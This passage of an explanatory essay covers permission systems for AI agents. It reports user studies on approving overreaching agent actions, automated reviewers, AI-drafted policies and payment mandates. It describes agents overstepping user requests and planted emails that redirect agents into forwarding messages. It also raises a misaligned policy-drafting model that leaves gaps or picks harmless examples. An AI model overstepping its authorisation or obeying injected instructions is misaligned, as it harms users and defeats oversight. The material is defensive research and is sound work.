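- **Automated review.** Before the study, a model had judged each action against the task. It allowed eight and left ten to the participant, including all seven overreaches.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of the four categories: spending, sending, deleting and private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

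In the first two groups, an overreach could happen only if a person approved it.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaches blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked the fewest overreaches. After Yan adjusted for differences between actions and their order, they blocked 20 percentage points fewer than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the automated-review group, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions go ahead, so the groups that blocked more overreaches didn't do so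 by refusing everything.

The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time. The 13-second difference from approving each action could easily be due to chance. Yan's figures imply that people spent about half a minute setting the rules, which they would need to do only once. On a second day like this one, the same rules might save about 45 seconds.

### Most rules postponed the decision

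The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask". Only 10 were "allow" and 16 were "never". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. The seven overreaches came up 245 times in this group, with these results:

```
Rule     Overreaches   What happened
allow         15       all ran automatically
never         31       all blocked automatically
ask          199       133 approved, 66 denied
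```

Of the 148 overreaches that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at the time. Few of the failures came from a badly chosen "allow" rule. The software left the decision to the participants, as they had told it to do.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible, because the categories were broad. Before the task, participants judged two examples in each category. Someone might let the assistant pay a small fee that a task required but refuse an optional extra, and no single rule for spending would fit both. Participants gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of the 140 cases, and chose "ask" in 53 of them.

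Broad categories don't explain everything. In another 22 cases, people had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11. Every action involving private information that day was an overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with a task. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask", but they couldn't have known which actions would come up, as is usually the case when people set rules in advance.

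Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between the other two options. It protects a user only if she says no when the agent later asks, even though it looks cautious on the settings page.

### Why did people approve more under their own rules?

The three groups saw identical descriptions of the overreaches, yet people with standing rules approved each one more often when the assistant asked:

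| Overreach | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
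| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

This difference accounts for the whole shortfall in protection. If people with rules had approved as rarely as those who approved each action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreaches, close to that group's 60%. Excluding the call to the airport, which many participants may have thought was simply helpful, widens the gap to 61% against 32%.

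Part of the difference may arise because people who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, which left some of the most cautious people out of the third column. But this can't explain all of the difference, because even if everyone who saw no prompt would have refused, the rate for standing rules would be 133 out of 245 (54%), still higher than in the other two groups.

Tiredness doesn't explain the result either, because the people who saw the most prompts refused the most overreaches. The remaining explanations are psychological, and the experiment can't separate them. People who have just set four rules may feel protected and become less careful. They may also treat "ask" as partial permission, since they have already decided against "never". Or the other design may have made people more alert. After approving an inbox search and a calendar entry, they may have noticed more easily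 that nobody had asked for a lounge pass. To test the first two explanations, a researcher could give some people "ask" rules by default and let others choose them, then show both groups the same prompts.

Some people approved the kind of action they had earlier rejected. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a similar example before the task, set the category to "ask", and was then asked to approve the overreach. Participants approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have reasonably reconsidered or been careless, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

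The study is also small and has one author. It lasted about 11 minutes with nothing real at stake, so people may have been freer with imaginary bank records than with their own. The three designs differ in several ways, including when people decide and how many actions each decision covers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan assigned only the earlier participants at random. Later recruits all joined the standing-rules group to bring its numbers up, and they make up 19 of its 35 members. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, but only 16 of them were in the standing-rules group.

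Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so a company that judged its permission settings by user satisfaction would have missed the difference in protection.

### What happens after thousands of prompts?

Over months of permission prompts, many users of coding agents stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, while its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Most of the commands in these prompts are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. The same users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when the question seems worth their time.

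Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode, the company's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk, but the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

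Independent surveys also find that experienced people often approve agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asking about seven types of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote, so developers who were careful with code weren't reliably careful with permissions.

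Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier use might explain both the knowledge and the habit, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

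Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of the 290 reports it examines to user review. In 80 of these, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script. Yan's participants at least saw descriptions such as "Read your private messages", and they still approved many of the requests.

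Developers do write standing rules for their agents, but often to stop the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive in practice. OpenAI noticed a sizable minority of its internal Codex users doing this. Such rules limit little, like the email records under which mailbox providers take no action on suspicious messages.

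Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", perhaps partly because they hadn't yet had to answer repeated prompts. After a month of prompts, they might have switched to "allow", as many programmers have. Nobody has followed ordinary users for long enough to find out. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, which is also a problem for any system that tries to learn a person's permissions from past clicks.

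### What products ask users to write

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They sorted the ways a person can take part in an agent's security decisions into five categories:

| Mechanism | What the person does | Products | Plugins | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
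| Boundaries | Chooses which folders, tools or networks the agent can reach | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | Says yes or no to an action | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Written rules | States what the agent may or may not do | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| Trust labels | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Intent checks | Nothing beyond making the request | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The figure for written rules may be too high. The survey's detailed list contains 14 rule mechanisms from only 11 products, and three of those mechanisms are from Claude Code.

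Most of these mechanisms aren't meant for people like Yan's participants. Wang and colleagues found that end users are meant to write the rules in four of the products' mechanisms. All four belong to coding tools, so those users are mostly programmers. Developers or administrators write the rules for most of the other mechanisms. None of the 13 papers on written rules relies on end users to write them in ordinary language. Most propose specialised languages or permission files, as Progent and AgentSpec do, while four, including Conseca, have a model draft the rules.

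Software tends to be less reliable at enforcing rules that are easier to write. Custom instructions in a chatbot's settings, like the prose files programmers write for coding agents, usually depend on the model to follow them. Stricter enforcement generally requires a configuration file or a programming language. One exception is a simple list of blocked commands, but its author has to know which commands are dangerous.

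People also find it easier to widen permissions than to narrow them. Each click on "always allow" gives the agent another standing permission, and Wang and colleagues found only two products that supported narrowing permissions again. They call this gradual widening "scope creep."

Trust labels are the clearest case of a specification that people could supply but no product asks for. A traveller might label a hotel's website "untrusted". The software would then track everything the agent learned from that site and prevent that information from affecting, say, where the agent sends a payment. Researchers have designed versions that need only a few labels, so effort alone doesn't explain why no product offers this. Wang and colleagues suggest that people can judge whether an action is risky but don't naturally think of data as trusted or untrusted. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.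 Companies may also prefer to label data themselves. Salesforce, for example, does this inside its business software without showing users the labels.

To examine what users can control, Michael and Roesner divide a permission system into three stages. The user states a preference, the system turns it into an internal rule, and something enforces that rule when the agent acts. If a traveller types "check with me before spending much", a model might turn "much" into $100 at the second stage, and ordinary software would then enforce that guess.

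The 21 proposals they reviewed let users state preferences in these ways, with one proposal counted twice:

| How the user states a preference | Proposals |
|---|---|
| In ordinary language | 6 |
| By choosing from fixed options | 5 |
| By assigning security labels | 3 |
| By writing structured rules | 2 |
| By writing any program they like | 1 |
| Not at all; the system predicts the rules | 5 |

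Six proposals accept ordinary language. Wang and colleagues found none that did, but they surveyed different systems. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Four let users choose from fixed options such as "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Agent mode had no permission settings for its browser and freely used Gmail there, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval for similar actions. The researchers found no setting to withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder within a session once a user had granted it. None of these menus would have let a user set a rule like "ask me about any payment over $100".

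### Automated reviewers and the count of zero

Wang and colleagues reported in May that no product had deployed an intent check, which they define as a system that checks the agent's actions against the user's request. Yet within weeks, Michael and Roesner had found automated reviewers in Claude and Codex.

The disagreement may come partly from definitions. An automated reviewer can be seen as a way to reduce approval prompts, and Wang and colleagues classed such features as runtime approval. They also relied on public documents, whereas Michael and Roesner used the products and, for Claude, read the messages logged in the browser.

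But Anthropic's auto mode closely fits the definition of an intent check. As Anthropic describes it, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and decides whether the user authorised each action. It treats anything the agent chose to do on its own initiative as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for some customers, so the count of zero was arguably wrong by April and is certainly out of date now.

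This weakens one of Wang and colleagues' main arguments. They found that 21 products had independently chosen human involvement and none relied on intent checks, and they took this as strong evidence for involving humans. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, as it already was for many Claude Code users. People still have a role. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI's automated reviewer leaves some decisions to users, such as whether Codex may control an app on their computer.

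With auto mode, users hardly need to specify anything beyond the task. They can tell the reviewer which services to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow, but Anthropic fills in all three lists by default. If users leave these lists unchanged, the reviewer has to infer their limits from the request, and it often fails. In an early test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the request as permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A written rule against overwriting history would have made that clear.

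### Rules for lamps and thermostats

Many people without technical training write one kind of formal rule, which connects a trigger to an action. They do this in smart-home apps and services such as IFTTT (short for "If This Then That"), with rules like "if the last person leaves home, turn off the heating". Experiments have found that people who have never programmed can quickly learn to write such rules, even with more than one condition. Many others install a rule that somebody else has published.

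These rules have two advantages over permission rules. They do something the user wants, usually within a day, and she can see when they go wrong because the lamp stays on. A permission rule that is too loose, like a website's weak script policy, may cause no visible problem until an agent does something it shouldn't.

People still make characteristic mistakes with trigger-action rules. A common one is to confuse an event, which happens at a moment, with a state, which lasts. The same mistake could undermine a budget for an agent:

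```
EVENT   when the total rises above $500      ask me
STATE   while the total is above $500        ask me before every payment
```

Suppose the agent has paid $310 for a flight and is about to book a $210 hotel, bringing the total to $520. Both rules make it ask, and the traveller agrees. The agent then finds a $90 airport transfer. Under the first rule it pays without asking, because the total has already risen above $500, but under the second it asks again. Many people would read the two rules as the same, but software would enforce either one exactly as written.

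People also forget to say when something should stop. They write a rule that turns on a light when someone enters a room and assume the light will go off afterwards. Someone who lets an agent read her email "to find the booking" may expect the access to end once the agent has found it. Rules can also conflict, or reveal more than their author intended. For example, if the rule is "Post my holiday photos as I take them", strangers can learn that the house is empty.

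Experience with smart homes suggests that ordinary people could manage rules that are narrower than the four in Yan's study and include a condition about the amount or the recipient. Wang and colleagues propose templates in which an expert writes the formal rule and the user fills in a blank, such as the amount above which the agent must ask. Yan suggests testing whether people choose "ask" less often with specific rules than with broad categories. Such a study should also check whether each rule does what the person who wrote it expects, because a traveller who wrote the first budget rule above would probably believe, mistakenly, that it limited every payment after $500.

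## Can an AI write the specification and the person only approve it?

Most people won't write a formal rule, but a language model can draft one in seconds from a sentence. Coding agents already draft most of the documents in spec-driven development, and some shopping agents draft the payment mandates that their users approve. Whether this helps depends on how often the drafts are wrong and whether the person approving them would notice the errors.

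### Specifications as the bottleneck

Lahiri argues that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code is now a shortage of specifications. AI produces code faster than people can review it, and the code usually looks right even when it isn't. Tools that prove properties of programs have improved for decades, but they can't check a program until somebody states what it should do. Lahiri calls the missing step intent formalization, which means automatically translating an informal request into statements that software can check.

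The least demanding of these statements are tests and ordinary contracts, which software checks by running the program. A logical contract is stricter because it covers every possible input, and a proof tool checks it before the program runs. The strictest are descriptions in a specialised language, which can be so complete that software generates the program from them. In a system called 3DGen, AI agents write such descriptions from prose standards, and the system has produced verified code for reading 20 network data formats.

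Models can already write useful specifications. Conditions that a model wrote caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed.

But a model can also formalize the wrong thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model restate one of the company's software kits in formal notation. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the specification it starts from. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying specifications are hard, but they are right about what a proof covers.

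### A specification that an empty answer satisfies

One of Lahiri's examples is a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Suppose Ana is free on 12, 13 and 14 March and Ben is free on 13, 14 and 15 March. The program should return 13 and 14. GPT-4 drafted a specification for this kind of task, which in plain English amounts to:

```
every day in the answer is in both lists
no day appears twice in the answer
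```

Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both lines, because an empty list contains no wrong days and no repeated ones. The first line should also require the answer to include every day that appears in both lists.

Lahiri proposes two measures that would expose this. A specification is sound if it accepts correct answers, and complete if it rejects wrong ones. To estimate completeness, software takes a correct answer, changes it in various ways and counts how many of the altered answers the specification rejects:

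| Answer | Drafted specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 13, 14 (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| 13, 14, 15 | rejects | rejects |
| 13, 13, 14 | rejects | rejects |
| 13 | accepts | rejects |
| no days | accepts | rejects |

Both versions are sound on this test. The draft rejects two of the four wrong answers, so its completeness is 50%, while the corrected version scores 100%. Across the full set of specifications, automated measures of this kind found three that reviewers had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

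The scores depend on the tests. The faulty draft looks better than it is if nobody tests it on an empty list, so Lahiri wants the altered answers to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. Somebody also has to supply the correct answers, and only Ana and Ben can say whether they wanted every shared day or just the earliest.

The same gap matters less for some agent rules than for others. An agent that does nothing obeys every constraint, which is usually acceptable because constraints exist to prevent harm. But it doesn't do what the person wanted, so a specification of the person's intent is useless if an idle agent can satisfy it.

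### How software drafts rules for agents

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a research system from Google that writes a new policy for every task. A model drafts the policy from the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. It doesn't see the contents of emails, where an attacker could plant instructions. For each tool, the model writes a condition and a reason in plain English, and ordinary software then checks every action against the conditions.

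In the slides for a talk on the system, Tsai and Bagdasarian show a policy for an assistant that works for Alice. In simplified form:

```
TASK          forward unread emails about urgent vulnerabilities
              to the engineer on call

send_email    allowed if   sender contains      "alice"
                           recipient contains   "@work.com"
                           subject contains     "urgent"
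              reason       the recipient must be on the work email
                           list, and the subject must contain "urgent"

delete_email  never
```

Someone who skimmed this would probably approve it, but it has at least three faults. It lets the agent send the emails to anyone at the company, not just the engineer on call. It stops the agent from forwarding an email titled "Server breach", however urgent, because the subject lacks the right word. And because the software looks for "@work.com" anywhere in the address, it would accept `eve@work.com.example.net`, which belongs to a different domain. The reason mentions a list of colleagues, but the software never checks that list.

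In a small trial with 20 office tasks, an agent with Conseca completed 12 on average, compared with 14 for an unrestricted agent and none for a read-only agent. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had told it to carry out tasks in urgent emails.

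A policy drafted at the start can't cover everything the agent learns later, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise it during the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email requests. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes permission to read emails and post on Slack. A solver, a program that works out what logical formulas imply, then compares the old and new policies. Software automatically applies a change that only removes permissions, but a change that adds any needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

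Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. Only 6% of the policy changes added permissions, so a human reviewer would have had few decisions to make. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with a setting that approved every addition.

However, the solver can check whether a permission has grown, but not whether it should have. By default, Progent also accepts the first draft without review. If the first draft for the Denver trip allowed payments of up to $5,000, a $4,000 payment would need no further approval.

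*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules that last longer than one task. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, a rule can require the agent to ask the user before making a bank transfer to someone who isn't a family member. People can write the rules or have a model draft them. Either way, the example rule works only if the software can accurately identify family members.

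Amazon sells a similar service to companies. Its Automated Reasoning checks turn a prose document, such as a policy on parental leave, into variables and logical rules, which staff can edit and test on sample questions. When a chatbot answers an employee, a model translates the conversation into those variables and a solver checks the answer against the rules. The translation could therefore go wrong when the company sets up the policy and again with every answer.

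### How accurate are the drafts?

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed figures, from a test with a simulated household robot. They summarised the robot's dangers in ten guidelines, such as not putting unsuitable objects on a stove burner, and had OpenAI's o1 turn these into rules. They gave the model 25 of 250 dangerous tasks as examples and used the other 225 for the test. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%.

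The paper seems to have swapped the two labels. Recall normally means the share of dangerous tasks that the rules stop, so 71% would mean they missed almost three in ten, but one of the paper's tables gives that share as 95.56%, which is exactly 215 of the 225. Wang and colleagues calculated the 70.96% using safe versions of the tasks as well, and 215 is 70.96% of 303. If that is how they calculated it, the rules stopped 303 tasks, 88 of them safe, and their main fault would be that they were too strict.

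Some mistakes made the rules too strict, and others made them too permissive. o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. Another rule failed to prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

OpenAI's o1 drafted rules for self-driving cars from six traffic requirements without seeing any examples, and the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. In one of the failures, the car should have kept to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the drafted rule applied the limit only in the fast lane. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes than o1, which dates from 2024, but even a more capable model can't recover details the person never gave. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys dozens of newer systems and likewise concludes that such checks are correct only if the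 translation preserves the intended restriction.

### Can people spot a bad draft?

People are bad at judging formal specifications. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people looked at positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a specification that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

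Siu and colleagues showed participants specifications as logical formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This is a problem for systems such as VeriPlan that translate a formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it, because the user may understand every word without seeing what the rule permits.

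People tended to approve specifications, which is the most worrying result for safety. They were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have found one winning plan and stopped looking. The 13 people who knew formal methods scored somewhat better on average but were just as confident when they were wrong.

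The game was new to everyone and the task was harder than reading a budget, so the 45% shouldn't be applied directly to agent permissions. But reviewing a permission rule takes the same kind of reasoning, because the reviewer has to think of the worst action the rule allows, not the one she has in mind.

People seem to judge single cases more accurately. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants were right more often, although they had more training and only two answers to choose from.

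TiCoder, a coding tool, does this systematically. A model writes several versions of a program, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the developer one of these inputs with a possible output and asks whether that output is right. For the shared-elements task, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the developer says no, TiCoder discards the versions that keep duplicates.

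*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), which Lahiri co-wrote, reports a user study of TiCoder with 15 professional developers. They judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it, and found the work less mentally demanding with it. The effect is large, but the sample was small, the programs were short benchmark problems and the researchers were testing their own tool. The study also doesn't show that people without programming experience could use such a tool to judge an agent's permissions.

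More recent evidence on human review is mixed. In one Progent test, a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, and no attack succeeded. So a careful reviewer can catch what the software misses, at least on a benchmark. But most developers in Agarwal and colleagues' study didn't read AI-drafted specifications in full, and Yan's participants with standing rules approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. An experiment like Yan's with AI-drafted rules, some deliberately faulty, would show how ordinary users compare with the Progent reviewer.

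### What to show instead of a formula

Suppose a model has drafted a budget rule for the Denver weekend. The software could ask the traveller to approve it in several ways:

| What she sees | For the Denver budget | Why she might miss a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | `flight + hotel < 500 → pay` | She has to read the notation and imagine the cases it covers |
| English version | "Pay if the flight and hotel together cost less than $500." | It sounds right whether or not she expected it to include fees |
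| Example | "Flight $310, hotel $180. The agent would pay." | Many different rules would give the same result |
| Counterexample | "Flight $310, hotel $180, then $70 in fees at check-in. The agent would still pay. Is that all right?" | She can easily answer, but someone has to think of the case first |

A counterexample here is a case where the rule might do something she doesn't want. Software can find some of these if it has more than one draft of the rule. Say one model drafts a rule that applies the $500 limit to the flight alone, and another drafts one that applies it to the flight and hotel together. A solver can look for a trip that the two rules treat differently, such as a $450 flight with a $180 hotel. Once the traveller says whether the agent should book it, the software can discard one of the drafts.

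If every question split the remaining drafts in half, five answers would be enough to pick one out of 32. Real questions won't split them so evenly, and a careless answer would eliminate the right draft. Still, answering a few questions about prices is much less work than learning a notation, and the person can't just say yes to all of them by reflex, because sometimes the right answer is no.

Siu and colleagues similarly suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, because a person who must choose can't simply agree. They also suggest showing example runs beside each specification.

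None of this helps if all the drafts have the same gap. If every model omitted hotel fees, the drafts would not differ on them, so the software would never prompt the person about them.

### Who chose the properties for 123 libraries?

In some cases nobody needs to be asked what they want, because almost everyone wants the same thing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (reusable packages of code). Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

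Most of the specification came from that project's existing fuzz tests, each of which passes arbitrary data to part of a library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the ordinary tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

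EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 of these tests and show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). People made the important choices. The people who wrote the fuzz tests had decided which parts of each library to exercise, programmers had written the assertions, and Anthropic and Theorem decided to prove that nothing would fail. Claude therefore didn't have to guess what anyone wanted when it wrote about 180 million lines of proof.

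Memory safety means, roughly, that a program never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. The definition is the same for a photo viewer and a banking app, and nobody has to ask users whether they want it. But travellers' wishes vary from person to person, and they concern things the processor can't detect, such as hotels and fees. A memory-safe booking program could therefore still send a traveller to the wrong city.

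Programmers call mistakes like the Dallas one logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. They are harder to find than memory errors because they rarely cause failures that automated tools detect.

The same project went beyond checking for crashes in at least one case. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, matches the format's published standard, RFC 1950. That is a much richer property, but engineers had written the standard three decades earlier, and no such document exists for what one person wants from a weekend.

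### Who checks the translator?

If one AI drafts the rules for another, people have to trust the drafter. The drafter could leave a gap by mistake, or on purpose if it is misaligned. Another model could check the draft, but people would then have to trust the checker. This regress is the most serious objection to having an AI write the specification. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a version of this objection against Conseca, whose guarantees assume that the model drafting the policy is safe. It adds that an attacker who had taken over the agent could predict the policy and combine permitted steps into something harmful.

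For proofs, the chain of checks is short. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, verified program called a proof checker will reject it. The checker can do this because the rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid. No program can check a specification this way, because whether it is right depends on what a person meant.

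The translator has fewer ways to fail than the agent, though that doesn't make it trustworthy. It takes no actions, a person can inspect its output before the agent acts, and in a design like Conseca's it never reads text from strangers.

Using several models as translators helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two models gets 10% of its drafts seriously wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1% of the time, and a solver could flag most of the other errors because the drafts would disagree. But if half of one model's mistakes also appeared in the other's draft, both would be wrong in the same way 5% of the time, and the solver would find no disagreement to flag. Some overlap is likely because models learn from much of the same text.

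Ordinary software can limit the damage even when every translator is wrong. In Progent, a user or company can set general rules that no draft for a particular task can override. If the traveller's general rule caps any single payment at $600, the agent can't pay more than that, even if a faulty draft allows $5,000. She still has to choose the cap herself, but only once, which is no harder than setting a limit on a bank card. This seems to be the best answer to the regress for risks that fit into a simple cap or ban, but it does little to stop an agent from emailing the wrong colleague.

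Another reply is to minimize what people must trust. In September 2026, Claude completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof took 13 million lines. Nobody needs to read them, because a mathematician only has to check that the one-line theorem and its definitions are stated correctly.

But a short specification can still be hard to judge. The ones in Siu and colleagues' experiment contained only 17 to 49 symbols, and the shorter ones weren't significantly easier to judge. A one-line budget also leaves out most of what a traveller cares about, whereas Fermat's one line states everything mathematicians wanted to prove.

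Examples also reduce the need to trust the translator. If ordinary software runs the drafted rule on a $560 weekend and shows that the agent would pay, the traveller learns what the rule does without relying on the translator's description. A misaligned translator could choose only harmless examples, so it shouldn't choose them. A solver could instead search for extreme cases, such as the largest payment a rule allows or an address outside the company that it accepts. Searching for an outside address would have exposed the fault in Alice's email policy.

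However, a solver can search only among things the specification mentions. If there is no field for fees, it can't construct a case that includes one. The traveller may learn of the fee only at the hotel desk and add the field for next time, much as programmers add instructions after an agent makes a mistake. Learning this way is tolerable when the mistake is a $70 charge, but not when it is as serious as a deleted inbox.

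## Will payments lead people to state their wishes in structured form?

When an agent books the wrong hotel, somebody loses money, so payment companies have a strong reason to record what the user allowed. This will probably lead many people to approve structured limits on their agents, but few to write them. In AP2, Google's payment protocol, the shopping agent drafts the limits, which mostly cover price, shop and date.

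### One purchase, step by step

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. A user who is present approves the final purchase. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she approves an open version of each mandate, which contains limits. The agent later adds a closed version for a specific purchase.

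The example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pair of limited-edition trainers. In simplified form, the user approves this:

```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE   item       SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold
                        quantity   1
                        merchant   Demo Merchant

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE    amount     at most $200
                        payee      Demo Merchant

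BOTH                    usable by  this agent only
                        expire     after one hour
```

The purchase then goes as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The user tells the shopping agent what she wants, and the agent drafts both open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface" displays them. This is a screen controlled by ordinary software instead of a language model, such as a wallet app. The user confirms, for example with her fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. She can now leave.
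3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop sends back a signed checkout for the trainers at $199.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for exactly this checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as the company behind a digital wallet. The company's software checks the signatures, the price and the payee, then releases a payment token.
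6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop's software checks the item, quantity and merchant, and its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout.

Suppose the price rises to $209 before the agent checks out. The payment mandate stores amounts in cents, so at step 5 the software compares 20,900 with the limit of 20,000 and rejects the payment. The agent receives a signed receipt with an error code but no token, so the shop can't charge the card. The agent can look for a lower price until the hour is up, or ask the user to approve a higher limit.

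If the agent instead put the wrong size in the cart, the price would still be $199 and the payment check would pass. Only the shop's check would catch the mistake, because the payment mandate identifies the cart by a code that hides its contents to protect the user's privacy. The shop therefore has to enforce a limit on its own sales, and it has little reason to do so carefully unless it expects to lose the money in a later dispute.

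AP2 also requires companies to reject any limit that their software doesn't recognise. Internet Explorer, by contrast, accepted P3P codes that websites had made up. A company that can't check a limit may bring the user back to approve the purchase herself.

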